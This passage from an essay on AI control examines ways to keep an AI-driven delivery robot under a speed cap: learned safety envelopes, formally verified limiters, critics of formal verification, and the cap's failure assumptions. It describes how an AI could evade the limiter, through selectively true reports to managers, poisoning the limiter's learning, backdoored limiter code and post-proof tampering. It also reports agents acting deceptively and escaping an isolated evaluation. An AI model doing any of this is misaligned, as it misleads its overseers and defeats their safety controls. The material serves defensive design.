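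An AI could also get around the limiter by influencing the people who can raise the cap. If it writes the weekly report for the robot's operator, it could list every delivery the cap delayed and leave out the near misses. Each statement would be true, and a manager who read only that report might reasonably ask for a higher cap. The outside body that approves such requests should therefore get its evidence from the limiter's log and from independent reports of near misses.

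AI agents that work on computers already behave somewhat like this. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In August, METR and Redwood Research reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that hundreds of AI agents had reached outside a supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation and joined an attack on another company.

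A network that only turns camera images into steering has far fewer ways to act than those agents. The difference shrinks if a maker connects the robot to a language model that plans its routes, sends messages and places orders. The limiter still holds the robot to 20 mph, but the maker also has to restrict whom the AI can contact and what it can order.

### Envelopes that a separate system learns

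A limit that changes with the situation can block some of these plans. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposes one that a separate system would learn and people would supervise. People are too slow to approve each action of a fast AI, but they can still adjust the bounds within which it acts.

Manheim compares three kinds of bounds. Provable bounds, such as the RSS following distance, need a good model of how the system moves. Simple heuristic bounds need no model but offer much weaker protection. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when a price moves too far, whatever the cause. A dynamic safety envelope falls between the two. An automated system monitors conditions and proposes new bounds when they change, and a person can review these bounds without having to keep up with the AI.

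A system that adjusts a delivery robot's speed limit might detect a street festival and lower the limit there from 20 mph to 5 mph for the day. A city employee could confirm the change in a few minutes while the AI controller kept adjusting the steering many times a second. The city or an industry body could run the system so that the robot's maker would not set its own limits.

A limiter that learns from data can be misled by it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps updating from the agent's new experience. To improve, the shield needs some data on actions it currently blocks, so safety and exploration conflict. An AI could also influence what a limiter learns. If it drove gently past a school for a month, the limiter might raise the speed it allows there. Manheim describes a similar risk with software that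 bans propaganda accounts, since an opponent could feed it misleading examples. The proposed remedy is to detect unusual changes in the data and set them aside until someone has reviewed them.

Manheim calls the approach "essentially a stop-gap measure" and has conceded that it does not scale to human-level AI, because a system aware of the constraints can try to get around them. A fixed cap is less vulnerable to this because driving data cannot change it. The learned system, like the other wider checkers, should therefore only be able to lower the limit.

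### When an AI writes the limiter's code

If engineers use the same AI to write the driving software and the limiter, one misreading of the requirements can affect both programs. Suppose the AI stores the limiter's trip point as 30.1, meaning km/h, but the sensor reports mph. The limiter will then cut motor power at 30.1 mph instead of 18.7 mph. If the AI also writes the test, the test may feed in a reading of 31, detect that the power went off and report a pass.

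A run on the rollers with a separate speed instrument would expose this error immediately. A deliberate flaw is harder to find. An AI trying to defeat the limiter could make the program ignore excess speed after one particular sequence of readings. A test bench can try all 4,096 speed readings one at a time, but a limiter that checks whether a change in speed is plausible also stores earlier readings, so sequences need testing too. At 1,000 tests a second, trying every pair of readings takes under five hours, every sequence of three takes about two years, and every sequence of four takes about 9,000 years.

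The limiter regains some of its independence if its engineers write the code themselves, or at least use a different AI model from the one behind the driving software. Two models may still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same public code. Keeping the program short helps more, because a person can then read every line and ask why the limiter needs to remember four readings. An AI can still be a useful extra reviewer, as long as its approval doesn't replace a person's.

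A machine-checked proof covers every sequence at once. The engineers would write the claim to be proved, which is that the program switches off its signal to the motor relay whenever the latest reading is at or above the trip point. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) stress in *Provably safe systems* that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. A small, trusted program checks each step, so the engineers don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

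Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding the method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and consider the last two steps the hard ones. It took people a huge effort to build the seL4 kernel and prove that it meets its specification, so Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to do such work quickly and at scale. A limiter is a good place to start because its specification is short.

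The proof would not catch the mistake in units if the specification contained the same mistake. It also applies only to the program the engineers verified. An AI with access to the computer that builds the final program could change the program after the proof. The AI should therefore have no access to the limiter's signing key, and someone should compare the signed program with one built on a separate machine.

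### Verified gatekeepers and their critics

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending formal proof from code to physical actions. Secure hardware would let a drone or robot act only after checking a proof that the action complied with a formal specification. The AI itself could be opaque, as long as it supplied a valid proof for each action. The hardware would also enforce rules about who could change the specification, which in a speed limiter would be the rules for raising the cap. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

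*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

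The earlier trip-point calculation is a small example. Its world model is the robot's highest acceleration, the limiter's delay and the sensor's error. Its specification is "never above 20 mph," and its verifier is a line of arithmetic. If the robot accelerates harder than the model assumes, it can exceed its cap even though the arithmetic is right.

Critics think such designs will fail at the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time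 working out directly what could go wrong.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This is a reasonable worry about an AI that might discover new physics, but a poor objection to a speed cap, because no likely revision would change how a 350-pound robot moves at 20 mph.

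A reply in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physicists have a complete formal understanding of the laws behind everyday life, and that engineers can design machines that can be verified. But an engineer can't learn from those laws how worn a particular brake pad is. Omohundro accepts that inaccurate models matter, and thinks that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary but that a powerful AI will look for their weaknesses and try to exploit them.

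The two sides disagree less about speed limiters than about AI in general, because a limiter's model has only a few quantities and a technician can measure each one. The critics have the stronger case when a gatekeeper would have to prove that a robot will never injure anyone, because that proof would require a model of pedestrians.

### Does a physical cap hold against any AI?

A more capable AI gets no extra torque from the same motor. In that sense, a physical cap holds however capable the AI is, but only under assumptions that the AI may be able to break:

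| Assumption | How it can fail | Does the AI's capability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter measures the true speed | The AI brakes the wheel that carries the sensor | Yes, it may find tricks that the designers missed |
| Every command to the motor passes through the limiter | The designers forgot a service port | Yes, it can search for one |
| The limiter's brakes can hold the robot | The slope is too steep or icy | Somewhat, because it chooses the route |
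| The limiter is working | A relay welds shut | Not for causing the failure, but it may detect and use one |
| Nobody raises the cap or replaces the limiter | A manager accepts a misleading report | Yes, probably more than for any other assumption |

Gravity can also accelerate the robot past the cap. A robot that drives off a ledge about 4 m high lands at more than 20 mph even if it was barely moving at the edge, and no limiter on its motor or brakes can prevent that. Anyone who claims that the robot can never exceed 20 mph therefore has to specify where it may drive, and something other than the speed limiter has to keep it there.

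Gearing depends on the fewest of these assumptions, because it has no sensor to mislead and no program to alter. If the maker also chooses motor electronics that can't weaken the motor's magnetic field, an AI could drive faster on level ground only if someone changed the gears or the battery. It would have to persuade a mechanic to do this for each robot, and a top-speed check would reveal the change.
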